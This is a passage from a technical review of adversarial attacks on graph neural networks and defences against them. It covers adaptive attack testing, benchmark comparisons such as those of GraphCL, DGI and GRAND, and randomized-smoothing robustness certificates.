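The defences gain between 9 and 30 points over an undefended GCN, but much less over the feature graph alone, which reaches 71.1%. RT-GCN is only 1.2 points ahead of it and De2GNN 4.3. The defences are much more accurate when there is no attack, so they are still worth having if attacks are rare. The rows aren't a ranking, because the budgets differ and even the two attacks with a 25% budget left the GCN at different accuracies.

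Removing one component at a time shows that the feature graph often contributes little. Li and colleagues attacked Cora with their own method, PEEGA, which needs neither labels nor access to the model. GNAT reached 83.1% with all three graphs and 82.8% without the feature graph. The topology graph alone reached 82.3%, although it contains every false edge, probably because false neighbours are less likely to be in the majority in a larger neighbourhood. Most of GNAT's measured robustness on Cora therefore comes from views that the attacker can alter.

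The same is true of De2GNN. On nodes with few neighbours in Cora, removing its feature graph lowered accuracy under attack from 74.9% to 74.8%, while leaving the dissimilar edges in place lowered it to 62.7%. Its main protection is therefore the filter that removes dissimilar edges, which an attacker who knows about it can try to avoid.

The low-rank filter contributes most to RT-GCN's robustness. With five Nettack changes per target in Cora, the full method reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 69.3% without the random edge changes and 61.2% without the filter. On Citeseer, the random changes added only 0.3 points, so they aren't a reliable source of robustness.

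GNAT, De2GNN and RT-GCN were not tested against adaptive attacks. To test GNAT, Li and colleagues made one set of poisoned graphs and used it against every defence. An adaptive attacker could choose edges that do the most harm in GNAT's two-step graph, or edges that the filters in De2GNN and RT-GCN would not remove.

Wu, Wu and colleagues ran what they call an adaptive test of CoG. They redirected Metattack at the features-only model and divided a budget of 20% between features and edges in various proportions. They found that CoG remained robust when the attack changed both. This was more demanding than attacking the edges alone, but it didn't target the way the two models train each other. An attacker who knew about that step could try to make one model assign wrong labels with high confidence in an early round, so that those labels enter the other model's training set.

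Wu, Wu and colleagues argue that CoG is harder to attack adaptively because its labelling step has no gradient. But this rules out only simple gradient attacks, and stronger attacks may still exist.

### Contrasting a GCN with a features-only network

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, apply the same division to contrastive learning. A GCN makes one view of each node and a network that sees only the node's own features makes the other. There is no random augmentation, and the loss doesn't push different nodes apart. It is simply

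1 − the average cosine similarity between each node's two vectors

After training, each node's final vector is a weighted sum of the two, often with equal weights.

A node's features and its neighbourhood each differ from the average for the node's class. If these two deviations are unrelated, combining the feature and neighbourhood vectors partly cancels this noise. If the deviations have the same size σ and a correlation of ρ, the average of the two vectors has a typical deviation of σ√((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.71σ when they are uncorrelated and σ when they are identical. Random augmentation tends to produce views with related deviations, because both views start from the same features and mostly the same edges.

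Zhao and colleagues tested the model against black-box and white-box attacks and report that it is more resistant than other contrastive methods on many datasets. For attacks made after training, a plausible explanation is that changing edges can't alter the features-only vector, so half of the final sum stays fixed if the two vectors are weighted equally. False edges added by poisoning, however, can also affect the weights of the features-only network, because the loss pulls the two vectors together during training.

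A white-box attack on this model is adaptive if it follows the gradient through the GCN and the weighted sum to the final classifier. Every step has a usable gradient, so a tester does not need to rely on a transfer attack.

### When similar features are a poor guide

Most defences that use features depend on linked nodes having similar features and similar nodes having the same class. This holds fairly well for citation networks. In the five datasets that Li and colleagues examined, more than 70% of edges join nodes of the same class. The tests of GNAT, CoG and De2GNN all used graphs of this kind.

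In other graphs, such as the networks of university web pages on which SepAttack did well, dissimilar nodes link to each other, so a filter that deletes edges between them would delete many genuine links. This should be less of a problem for Zhao and colleagues' model, because it doesn't delete edges and its second view doesn't use them. They designed the model mainly for these graphs and found it more accurate on them than more complicated methods.

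Features can also be uninformative. In Polblogs, a network of political blogs, each blog's only feature is its own identity number, so the similarity between any two blogs is zero. GNAT therefore couldn't build a feature graph and had to run on its other two graphs. PEEGA reduced GNAT's accuracy on Polblogs from 95.7% to 82.6% by changing 10% of the edges. This was a fall of 13 points, compared with 2 on Cora. Component counting has the opposite problem on Polblogs, because it makes all pairs of nodes equally similar.

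An attacker who can edit features can change the feature graph directly. In the four-paper example, replacing "neural" with "gene" in paper p takes two word flips and makes s the paper most similar to p, with a similarity of 0.67, while q's similarity falls to 0.41. Real papers contain more words, so this would usually take more flips. An attacker who can add nodes doesn't have to edit existing ones, because a new node that copies the target's features will be among the target's nearest neighbours.

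Li and colleagues argue that features are fairly trustworthy because attackers prefer to change edges. That preference depends on how the attack budget counts changes. Most budgets count a word flip and an edge flip equally, although an edge carries a whole set of features to a neighbour and a word is only one entry. When Li and colleagues made each word flip use less of the budget, PEEGA flipped more words and at first did more damage to a GCN. GNAT remained more accurate than the GCN at every setting they tested.

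However, PEEGA did less damage when feature changes counted least against its attack budget than it did at intermediate settings, which suggests that its search missed better attacks. The result is therefore weak evidence that GNAT withstands feature changes.

An attacker who can only change edges can still get past a similarity filter by adding edges between nodes that are similar enough. Jaccard similarity, which De2GNN uses for word features, is the number of shared words divided by the number of words that appear in either paper. It is 0 for p and r and 0.2 for p and s, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 deletes a false citation between p and r but keeps one between p and s. Adding p–s lowers p's output from 2.5 to 1.48, about 60% of the drop that p–r would have caused. Metattack doesn't take the filter into account when choosing edges, so it isn't designed to pick p–s over p–r.

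## Testing a defence with attacks that know how it works

Most of the defences described so far were tested against attacks designed for an ordinary GCN. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows exactly how the defence works and searches for changes that get round it. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tested seven popular defences this way, almost half were less robust than an undefended GCN. In a later adaptive test of contrastive methods, GraphCL did no better than a similar network with ordinary supervised training.

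### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

Suppose a network classifies 80% of the test nodes correctly, and an attack that changes 50 edges lowers this to 75%. Accuracy under the worst 50-edge attack is therefore at most 75%. A better search might find an attack that lowers accuracy to 50%, which would show that the first upper limit was loose. Certificates give a lower limit. If someone can also prove that 20% of the nodes will keep their correct predictions under any such attack, the worst-case accuracy lies between 20% and 50%.

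An attack gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness, so comparing two models can mislead if one limit is looser than the other. Researchers have spent years refining attacks on the GCN, so its limit is probably close to its true robustness. Reusing those attacks on a defended network gives a looser limit, which makes the defence look more effective than it is. Mujkanovic and colleagues think some of this bias remains even in their own study, because nobody has worked as hard on attacking each defence as on attacking the GCN.

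Defences for image classifiers had already failed against attacks that took account of how they worked. In one study, such attacks got past 10 methods for detecting attacks. In another, they broke 7 of 9 defences, which had worked by making gradients useless to the attacker.

### Building an adaptive attack in six steps

Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend the following procedure:

1. Understand the defence. It may filter edges before the network runs, change the training or change how the network combines neighbours, and each of these calls for a different attack.
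2. Probe for obvious weaknesses. Try changes that worked against a similar model, or an attack that needs no gradients. For a single target, their greedy brute-force attack tries every flip that touches the target or one of its neighbours, keeps the most harmful and repeats. On Cora-ML, a target with four neighbours has about 12,400 such flips per round.
3. Run a gradient attack through the defended model. Start with a cheap one that computes the gradient once, then move to PGD. For poisoning, use Metattack or Meta-PGD, which applies PGD to the meta-gradient and can therefore revise its earlier choices.
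4. Repair the gradients. If part of the defence has no usable gradient, replace it with a smooth approximation or remove it during the search. Then test the resulting graph on the complete defence.
5. Choose a suitable attack loss, such as the tanh margin. The probability margin, which compares the classes after the softmax, also works well.
6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as the number of steps and the learning rate. Metattack, for example, was often stronger when it simulated training with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, a more elaborate training method.

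The time needed to build a working attack varies a lot between defences. A first working attack on Jaccard-GCN, a defence that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes, took about half an hour, while one on SVD-GCN took three days.

SVD-GCN keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix, as RT-GCN does, and passes the result to an ordinary GCN. An attacker who ignores this filter wastes changes that it will remove, and the gradient through the filter is too unstable to be much use. During the search, Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore replaced the filter with an approximation:

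filter(A + ΔA) ≈ filter(A) + ΔA ∘ W

Here ΔA holds the attacker's changes, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. Each node's score, between 0 and 1, measures how much of a change in its row survives the filter, and Wᵢⱼ is the average of the scores of i and j. Scores of 0.9 and 0.5 give the edge a weight of 0.7. With these weights, the attack could avoid edges that the filter would remove, and it mostly joined nodes of very high degree.

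With a budget of only 2% of the edges, this brought SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML below 24%, far worse than the undefended GCN. The developers of SVD-GCN had tried their own adaptive attack, which did much less damage even though they allowed it fractional edges, so an adaptive attack can still be weak.

Randomness in training caused a different problem with Pro-GNN, the defence that learns a cleaner graph as it trains. Poisoned graphs worked well only if the defender used the same random seed as the attacker's simulation. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by training several copies with different seeds and attacking a randomly chosen copy at each step of PGD.

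### Forty-nine defences surveyed, seven tested

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and, before running any experiments, picked seven that covered most of the categories. GraphCL was one of the 49 but was not picked. GRAND represented its category, which consists mainly of augmentation and other changes to training. The study left out adversarial training, partly because simulating it inside a poisoning attack would have taken too much computation.

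The tests used Cora-ML and Citeseer with five random splits of the nodes, and covered both evasion and poisoning. Local attacks had 120 targets per split, each with 1 to 25 neighbours. For each budget, the researchers kept the most harmful graph that any attack found. They also retuned the GCN and most of the defences to make them more robust without losing clean accuracy, so poor default settings don't explain the results.

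To summarise a global attack, they plotted accuracy against budget and measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. Once the curve falls below that accuracy, the defender would do better to ignore the graph. For local attacks, they used the whole area under the curve.

Adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average, compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. The 40% is a reduction in area, not a 40-point fall in accuracy. For example, suppose a defence starts at 84% accuracy, a network that doesn't use edges reaches 60%, and the defence's accuracy falls in a straight line as more edges are changed. If a transferred attack has to change 8% of the edges to bring the defence down to 60%, and an adaptive attack only 4.8%, the area for the adaptive attack is 40% smaller.

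Some defences were less robust than the GCN, and most of the others were about as robust. Only GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the weighted mean over neighbours with something closer to a median, kept an advantage in some settings.

Jaccard-GCN failed because the attacker can choose edges that its filter keeps. Successful attacks joined nodes that shared some features, but they joined nodes of different classes as often as attacks on a plain GCN did. On the arXiv graph, a version using cosine similarity partly withstood a transferred attack, but did slightly worse than a plain GCN under adaptive PR-BCD.

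GNNGuard is a more elaborate similarity filter. At each layer it compares the current vectors of linked nodes, gives similar pairs more weight and drops any edge with a cosine similarity below 0.1. Adaptive attacks joined nodes with very similar features and relied more on deletions, which no filter can undo. The tester also has to restructure the code so that edges below the threshold still have a gradient, because the search uses gradients to choose which edges to add.

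Attacks designed for one defence, especially Pro-GNN, sometimes work on others. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore released their altered graphs as a quick first test. A defence that loses its advantage on any of these graphs isn't robust, but passing on all of them is only weak evidence of robustness. SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had not included the graphs made to attack it.

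### GRAND, the augmentation defence among the seven

GRAND, short for Graph Random Neural Network, hides random nodes' features during training. It then spreads the remaining features over the graph and classifies each node with an ordinary neural network:

1. Set all the features of randomly chosen nodes to zero. In the adaptive tests, each node had a 50% chance of this.
2. Average the features over zero to K steps through the graph: X̄ = (X̂ + ÂX̂ + … + ÂᴷX̂)/(K + 1), where X̂ is the partly hidden feature table.
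3. Classify each node from its row of X̄.
4. Do this for several random copies, four on Cora-ML, and train the network to classify the labelled nodes correctly in each.
5. Add a penalty if the copies disagree about a node, whether or not it has a label.

The penalty averages the copies' predictions, then sharpens the average by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are two classes, T is 0.5, and two copies assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to the first class. The average is 0.6, which sharpens to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. Training then pulls both copies' predictions for that class towards 0.69.

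The penalty lets GRAND learn from every node, which simple edge dropping can't do. But hiding a node's features only simulates the loss of information from a neighbour. The edges stay the same, so the network never trains on a node with a false neighbour, which is what most attacks create.

GRAND was hard to attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to fix the random seed to poison it, because the changing augmentations otherwise made the search too noisy. They also reduced the number of copies to one to save memory. Meta-PGD needed a good starting point as well, and it worked from a graph that had already damaged Pro-GNN but not from one that had damaged a GCN. A tester who stopped earlier would have overestimated GRAND's robustness.

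Against these attacks, GRAND still had an advantage over the GCN in some settings, though smaller than its developers had reported. It was a good choice on Citeseer but less convincing on Cora-ML. Deleting edges was unusually effective against it. Because GRAND doesn't filter out edges between dissimilar nodes, the edges that attackers added joined nodes at least as dissimilar as those joined in attacks on a GCN.

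### Adaptive attacks on GraphCL

Guerranti and colleagues tested GraphCL's robustness claim more directly in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods*. They trained each encoder without labels, froze its weights and trained a linear classifier on its output. After training, they attacked the encoder and classifier together with a budget of 5% of the edges. Freezing the encoder isolates what it learned from contrastive training, whereas GraphCL's own test also fine-tuned it on labels.

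The table gives accuracy, averaged over 15 runs, before and after the most harmful of several attacks, including PGD, PR-BCD and random flips. The drop as a share of clean accuracy is in brackets. The GCN and the graph isomorphism network (GIN) used standard supervised training.

| Dataset | GCN | GIN | GraphCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 73.98 → 68.04 (8.04%) | 66.02 → 46.05 (30.24%) | 65.93 → 40.29 (38.89%) |
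| NCI1 | 74.67 → 33.91 (54.59%) | 76.04 → 38.65 (49.17%) | 73.09 → 32.20 (55.94%) |
| DD | 70.02 → 8.58 (87.57%) | 63.44 → 16.17 (74.51%) | 68.85 → 15.74 (75.34%) |

(The accuracies for GraphCL on DD imply a drop of 77.1%, slightly more than the published 75.34%.)

Compared with the GCN, GraphCL looks much worse on PROTEINS, about the same on NCI1 and better on DD. But the GCN is probably the wrong baseline. The paper doesn't name GraphCL's encoder, but GraphCL's depth, width, learning rate and number of training epochs match GIN's on all three datasets and differ from the GCN's. If GraphCL used a GIN, about 22 of the 31 points between it and the GCN on PROTEINS come from the architecture.

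GraphCL's drop was larger than GIN's on all three datasets, by 8.7, 6.8 and 0.8 points. The difference is negligible on DD and uncertain on PROTEINS, where accuracy under attack varied by 7 to 10 points between runs. NCI1 gives the clearest evidence that contrastive training made the network less robust.

AD-GCL, another contrastive method, learns which edges to drop so that a view differs as much as possible from the original. It lost 64.28% of its accuracy on PROTEINS and 80.01% on NCI1, more than GraphCL on both. It may have lost more partly because its views never contain added edges, but its architecture also differed from GraphCL's.

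Some of the attacks were weak. Against GIN, PGD did less damage than random flips on all three datasets. On NCI1, accuracy was 71.59% under PGD and 54.47% under random flips. PR-BCD was far stronger than PGD on these small graphs, although it is only meant to save memory. The table uses the best attack in each case, but its accuracy figures may still be well above the true worst case. A typical NCI1 graph has 27 nodes and about 29 bonds, so 5% is one or two changes. Trying all 351 possible single flips would have been a useful check.

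### DGI and the node classification results

The same study tested methods for node classification, including Deep Graph Infomax (DGI). The table shows the share of clean accuracy lost to the best attack.

| Dataset | GCN | GraphCL | DGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 23.50% | 24.00% | 9.08% |
| Citeseer | 25.46% | 21.89% | 7.47% |
| Pubmed | 24.31% | 27.33% | 5.23% |
| arXiv, main text | 82.67% | 72.65% | 11.45% |
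| arXiv, appendix | 27.33% | 41.75% | 11.45% |

The two sets of arXiv results contradict each other. GraphCL is more robust than the GCN in the main text and less robust in the appendix, so neither comparison is usable until someone repeats the experiment. (The dataset table also has errors. The numbers of graphs it lists for NCI1 and PROTEINS are the numbers of nodes in Citeseer and Pubmed.)

On the three smaller networks, GraphCL's drop in accuracy was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the GCN's. But GraphCL was less accurate before the attack, so its accuracy under attack was lower on all three, which can't be seen from the relative drop alone. On Cora, accuracy under attack was 54.71% for GraphCL and 59.35% for the GCN.

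DGI trains a GCN and a scoring function together to tell a graph's real node vectors from false ones, rather than to match two altered views. The real vectors come from running the GCN on the original graph, and the false ones from running it on a copy with the same edges but corrupted features. To tell them apart, the scoring function uses a summary of the graph made by averaging the real vectors.

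Guerranti and colleagues suggest that learning to recognise corrupted graphs may explain why DGI lost so little accuracy, but they didn't test this. DGI's depth and width can't fully explain the small loss, because on Cora GraphCL also had a single layer with 512 numbers per node and lost 24%.

The attack may also have failed. Random flips help check this because they don't use gradients. Under random flips on Cora, DGI lost 0.7% of its accuracy, compared with 1.3% for the GCN and 1.6% for GraphCL, and DGI lost least on the other three networks too. This suggests that DGI is somewhat more stable. But on Pubmed, DGI's drop in accuracy was only about 30% smaller than the GCN's under random flips, while it was 78% smaller under the best attack. Weak attacks could account for some of that difference. The paper doesn't state which loss function the attack used, and a poor choice can make a global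 attack ineffective.

Two quick checks would be to run DGI on the graphs that damaged the GCN and GraphCL, and to repeat the attack with the tanh margin. For single targets on Cora, a tester could be more exact and try all 2,707 edge flips that touch the target, because with only one layer, a node's output depends on its own edges and its neighbours' degrees. Until someone does this, DGI is promising but not yet established as a defence.

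### When the attacker doesn't know the defence

The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues uses grey-box attackers, who don't know which model or defence they face. Each attack computes its changes on a fixed substitute model, usually a GCN, and the tester then applies them to the real target. Of the more than 453,000 experiments, 354,501 were training runs to choose model settings and 98,960 tested attacks.

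Each test used five random splits, three runs per split and 50 targets that the model had classified correctly. The targets included the 10 with the most neighbours and the 10 with the fewest. The table shows the percentage of targets on Cora that the model misclassified when each attack changed one edge after training.

| Attack | GCN | GNNGuard | GRAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 13.20 | 6.27 | 34.13 |
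| FGA | 27.87 | 6.67 | 11.87 |
| Nettack | 29.60 | 6.80 | 12.67 |
| PGD | 29.33 | 6.80 | 13.73 |
| PR-BCD | 32.13 | 8.13 | 14.40 |
| SGA | 26.27 | 8.40 | 14.13 |
| GOttack | 28.53 | 8.40 | 12.93 |
| Average | 26.70 | 7.35 | 16.27 |

FGA uses gradients to choose which edges to flip, SGA searches only a small part of the graph around the target, and GOttack uses nodes' structural roles to narrow the search.

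GNNGuard does very well here, although it wasn't one of the two defences that kept an advantage in the adaptive study. The two results are compatible because attacks computed on an ordinary GCN aren't designed to avoid GNNGuard's filter.

Ngo and colleagues also ran PR-BCD directly against defended models, and the results differed only marginally from those obtained with a substitute model. But they did not test attacks designed to get round a particular defence. Running a standard attack through the defended model is only the third of the six steps, and with SVD-GCN and GRAND the later steps made a large difference.

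### The naive baseline that beat GRAND

L¹D-RND is a deliberately simple attack that doesn't use a model. For each change, it chooses at random between adding and deleting an edge. To add an edge, it samples nodes at random and links the target to the sampled node with the most neighbours. To delete one, it samples the target's neighbours, adds up each one's feature values and those of the nodes around it, and removes the edge to the neighbour with the largest total.

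This attack was the weakest against the GCN but by far the strongest against GRAND. With one edge, it misled 34.13% of GRAND's targets on Cora, at least as many as any attack misled on the undefended GCN. The standard deviation between runs was 15 points, so that small difference could be chance. With two edges, it misled 63.47%, compared with 53.87% for the best attack on the GCN. On Citeseer, it misled 45.47% of GRAND's targets with one edge, compared with at most 34.53% of the GCN's for any attack.

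A plausible reason is that GRAND averages features over several steps, so one link to a well-connected node brings in features from a large part of the graph. Ngo and colleagues found that adding edges to such nodes often did more harm than the full method, but they didn't test this explanation for GRAND.

Averaging over attacks hides GRAND's weakness. The benchmark's main text ranks GRAND as the second-best defence on networks where linked nodes usually share a class, though the appendix gives that place to RUNG, which reduces the influence of edges between dissimilar nodes. GRAND's average of 16.27% on Cora looks much better than the GCN's 26.70%, but six of the seven attacks used a substitute model that behaves differently from GRAND. The average is what to expect from an attacker who picks one of the seven at random. An attacker who can try several will soon find the one that works, which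 takes almost no computation.

A very low attack success rate can be misleading too. On Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages where linked nodes often belong to different classes, no attack succeeded against GNNGuard on any target, because GNNGuard had deleted every edge in the graph.

### How the choice of targets changes the result

When an attacker can change a fixed number of edges, models are much harder to mislead about well-connected nodes. On Cora, three of the strongest attacks misled undefended models on an average of 88% of targets with one neighbour, 61% with five, 31% with 10 and 18% with 15. Taking degree into account when choosing targets lowered the attacks' success rate by an average of 9.8 percentage points. The difference was 26 points in one case on Pubmed, where PR-BCD attacked a GCN by changing three edges.

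Whether well-connected nodes are safer depends on how the tester sets the attacker's budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues let the budget grow with the target's degree and found that local attacks succeeded equally often on nodes with one neighbour and nodes with five. Well-connected nodes may therefore be no safer if the attacker can change the same share of their edges. A fixed budget makes more sense if each fake link is about equally hard for the attacker to add.

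Attack success also depends on how the tester tunes the model. When Ngo and colleagues chose each model's settings by its accuracy on clean validation data, attack success changed by between −16.4 and +19.1 points compared with fixed settings. Testers should therefore compare a defence with a baseline they have tuned just as carefully.

### Which kind of test to run

| What the tester wants to know | Suitable test |
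|---|---|
| Whether a defence works, or which of two defences is better | Adaptive attacks with full knowledge |
| How exposed a system is to outsiders who don't know its defence | Several attacks on substitutes and a naive baseline, reporting the worst result as well as the average |
| Whether a new defence deserves a longer test | The released collection of altered graphs |
| Whether one edge can mislead a small graph or a single node | Every permitted flip |

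A test with an attacker who does not know about the defence is valid only as long as real attackers do not know about it either. If the defence is public, or attackers can try repeatedly and learn from the results, the result under adaptive attack is the safer guide. An operator who keeps the model private and limits queries can reasonably consider both results.

### Judging a published claim, with GraphCL as the example

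1. Write down exactly what the test covered. GraphCL's covered structure2vec, one artificial task, graphs of 15–20 nodes and attacks from 2018. It doesn't cover GCNs, molecules or social networks.
2. Find out which network the attacker searched against. You and colleagues don't say, so GraphCL may have faced only a transfer attack.
3. Ask whether a stronger attack was available. GraphCL's test left out both GeneticAlg and an exhaustive search.
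4. Look for signs that an attack failed. GraphCL's largest gain, against GradArgmax, tells us almost nothing for this reason.
5. Check the baseline. GraphCL's developers probably copied theirs from the 2018 results, and the PROTEINS comparison with GIN shows how much the choice of baseline can matter.
6. Use the most harmful attack, and compare both the accuracy that remains and the drop from clean accuracy. For GraphCL this means RL-S2V, against which pre-training helped with three and four layers but not with two.
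7. Check how much the results vary between training runs. GraphCL's figures probably come from one run each, so the size of its gains is uncertain.
8. Look for independent tests on other data. Guerranti and colleagues found no benefit over GIN on three real datasets. They froze the encoder and used different attacks, so this wasn't a repeat of the original test, but it is the better evidence about real graphs.
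9. Restate the claim so that it fits the evidence. GraphCL pre-training probably made three- and four-layer networks harder for RL-S2V to mislead on small artificial graphs. There is no good evidence that it protects a GCN, or any network on real data, from an attacker who knows about it.

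## Certifying predictions by voting over randomly altered copies

A certificate is a proof that no change within a given budget can alter a particular prediction, so it holds no matter how good future attacks become. Random edge dropping helped Dai and colleagues' GCN only slightly when they used it in training, but it can provide such a proof if the defender also uses it at prediction time, a technique called randomised smoothing. So far its guarantees cover only small budgets, and some published guarantees are no better than what a network gets by ignoring the edges.

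### From random copies to a proof

The defender replaces a single run of the network with a vote:

1. Make many copies of the graph, dropping each edge with probability β in each copy.
2. Run the same trained network on every copy.
3. Give the target the class with the most votes.
4. From the votes, compute a lower limit on the class's true vote share, which is the share it would get over infinitely many copies.
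5. Find the largest number of edge changes that can't overturn the majority.

If an attacker adds k edges, the defender's random dropping removes all of them from a given copy with probability β^k. That copy is then indistinguishable from a copy of the clean graph. Even if the network misclassifies every other copy, the vote share moves by at most 1 − β^k.

The table works this out for β = 0.9, two classes and a true vote share of 0.75.

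| Edges added | Chance that all vanish | Largest shift | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.271 | 0.479 |

The bound certifies two added edges but not three, because 0.479 is below half. With more than two classes, the same shift can also raise the runner-up's share. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, therefore require the leader's share minus the shift to exceed the runner-up's share plus the shift.

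A prediction that fails this test may still withstand three added edges. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, calculate the exact worst case over all possible classifiers, which here is milder than the test's bound. The copies from which all three edges vanish are ordinary copies of the clean graph, so 75% of them still vote correctly. The correct share is therefore at least 0.729 × 0.75 = 0.547, which is above one half and certifies the prediction against three edges. A fourth edge would lower this bound to 0.492, which is too low to certify the prediction.

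The simple bound also holds for deletions, since the random dropping might have removed those edges anyway. But the exact calculation gives a much stronger guarantee for deletions. The clean graph could have produced every copy of the attacked graph, and such copies make up a share β^k of the clean graph's copies. Even if all the clean graph's wrong votes came from these copies, the wrong share of the attacked graph's votes would be only 0.25/β^k, which stays below half for up to six deletions.

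### Estimating the vote

The defender can run only a limited number of copies, so they estimate the vote share with a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions. If 150 out of 200 copies vote for the leading class, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.64, and the simple bound certifies only one added edge. With 7,500 votes out of 10,000, the limit rises to about 0.74 and the bound certifies two added edges. When the top two classes are too close to separate, the voting classifier abstains.

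Each certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, 0.1% in this example. It also applies only to the voting classifier, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to run the model on hundreds or thousands of altered copies to make a prediction. For node classification, the same set of copies can be used for every node.

### Why more dropping costs accuracy

Even a unanimous vote can't certify a prediction against k added edges if β^k is 0.5 or below. Raising β allows certification against more added edges but removes more of the graph.

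| β | Most added edges it can certify | Copies in which a paper with four neighbours loses them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 68 | 96% |
| 0.999 | 692 | 99.6% |

At β = 0.999, the network classifies nearly every paper from the words in that paper. The certificate is still valid, but it protects the prediction against changes to edges that the network hardly uses.

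Adding random edges as well as dropping them can certify predictions against more added edges, because a random copy of the clean graph might then contain the attacker's edge. But graphs have far more missing edges than existing ones. Flipping every pair with a probability of 0.01 would give each node in Cora-ML about 28 random neighbours, compared with about six real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use separate probabilities for adding and dropping edges.

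### Certifying a contrastive encoder

A contrastive encoder outputs vectors instead of classes, so certifying it requires a definition of robustness that doesn't use labels. Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning*, provide one, together with a method called RES (randomised edgedrop smoothing). Let v be a node or a graph, v⁺ a positive sample, such as another view of v, and v⁻ a negative sample, which comes from something else. The encoder h is robust at v for a budget of k if every v′ made by adding up to k edges satisfies

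s(h(v′), h(v⁺)) > s(h(v′), h(v⁻)) for every v⁻

where s is cosine similarity. An attack succeeds only if it moves the vector closer to some negative sample than to the positive one.

Their main theorem converts similarities into probabilities and then applies the voting argument. The match between v′ and v⁺ is safe if

p⁺ − p⁻ > 2Δ

Here p⁺ is a lower bound on the probability that a randomly thinned copy of v matches v⁺, and p⁻ is an upper bound on the probability for the best-matching negative sample. The shift Δ is 1 − cβ^k, where c is at most 1 and depends on how many edges remain after dropping. The factor c makes the certificate stricter than necessary, though still valid, because β^k is already the exact probability that all k edges are dropped.

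Another theorem extends the guarantee to any classifier later trained on the vectors. This can't hold in general, because a badly trained classifier can give the wrong class to a stable vector. The proof shows only that a training loss is below 1, and a misclassified example can have a loss below 1. The published certified accuracies don't depend on this theorem, because Lin and colleagues compute p⁺ and p⁻ from the final classifier's votes, which gives ordinary smoothing certificates for the encoder and classifier together.

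RES trains with an existing contrastive method but drops extra edges from one of the two views. Lin and colleagues applied it to GRACE for node classification on Cora, Pubmed, arXiv and Coauthor-Physics, a network of physicists, and to GraphCL for graph classification on MUTAG, PROTEINS and a set of 41,127 molecules. They used a two-layer GCN as the encoder and computed each certificate from 200 randomly altered copies of the graph, at 99.9% confidence. Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes or graphs for which the voting classifier's prediction is correct and no attack within the budget can change it.

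On arXiv, certified accuracy was 43.96% for up to 10 added edges. This certificate requires β^10 to exceed 0.5, so β must have been above 0.93, and the average node kept fewer than 7% of its edges in each copy. At β = 0.999, certified accuracy hardly changed with the number of added edges, as expected when the classifier receives almost no edges. The certified figures were not compared with those of a network that ignores edges, so it's unclear how much the remaining edges contributed.

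Lin and colleagues also ran attacks after training. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy of GRACE, then that of GRACE with RES. Random additions and PR-BCD had a budget of 10% of the edges, while TDGIA added as many fake nodes as there were targets.

| Dataset | No attack | Random additions | PR-BCD | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.1 / 79.7 | 74.5 / 79.1 | 75.8 / 78.5 | 22.4 / 78.7 |
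| Pubmed | 79.5 / 79.5 | 75.0 / 78.2 | 73.2 / 78.8 | 50.6 / 77.0 |
| Physics | 94.0 / 94.7 | 92.6 / 94.2 | 89.2 / 94.1 | 52.2 / 93.8 |
| arXiv | 65.1 / 65.2 | 59.0 / 60.0 | 55.7 / 58.3 | 40.3 / 46.9 |

RES did better under every attack, and the gains against fake nodes were very large on the three smaller networks. But PR-BCD did less damage to GRACE on Cora than random additions did, which suggests the attack was failing. The attacker also didn't know the encoder. An adaptive attacker would optimise against the vote itself by averaging gradients over many random copies. For whole graphs, the only attack tested was random.

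Dropping edges also worked much better than randomly adding and dropping them. When Nettack made three changes per target on Cora, RES, which only drops edges, classified 79.4% correctly, while the version that did both classified at most 27% correctly.

### Repairing the copies before the vote

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AuditVotes*, try to undo the damage that the random changes cause. To certify predictions against added edges, they keep each real edge with probability 0.4 and add each missing edge with probability 0.2. On Cora-ML this gives each node about 560 random neighbours. A GCN trained on such copies is right 14% of the time, about the same as guessing at random among the dataset's seven classes.

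Their most effective repair, SimAug, scores every pair of nodes by the similarity of their features. It learns from the training graph which features matter for predicting an edge. In each copy, it deletes edges with low scores and adds missing edges with high ones. It sets the two thresholds so that it deletes about as many edges as were randomly added and adds about as many as were randomly deleted. In Cora-ML, about 85% of the original edges join nodes of the same class. This share fell to 17% in the random copies and rose to 92% after the repair.

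The repair doesn't weaken the proof, because smoothing certificates work for any classifier, including a repair step followed by a GCN. The scores depend only on features, which the attacker can't change in this threat model, so the program computes them once and reuses them for all 10,000 copies. The whole procedure took under 10 minutes on Cora-ML, about the same as without the repair.

AuditVotes also has a confidence filter, which counts a copy's vote only if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, followed by certified accuracy for 20 changes. To certify deletions, Lai and colleagues dropped edges with probability 0.8 and added none.

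| Dataset and change | No repair | SimAug | SimAug and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, additions | 14.0 → 14.0 | 75.0 → 71.2 | 75.2 → 71.3 |
| Citeseer, additions | 14.7 → 14.7 | 70.9 → 70.9 | 72.6 → 72.6 |
| Pubmed, additions | out of memory | 80.0 → 80.0 | 80.0 → 80.0 |
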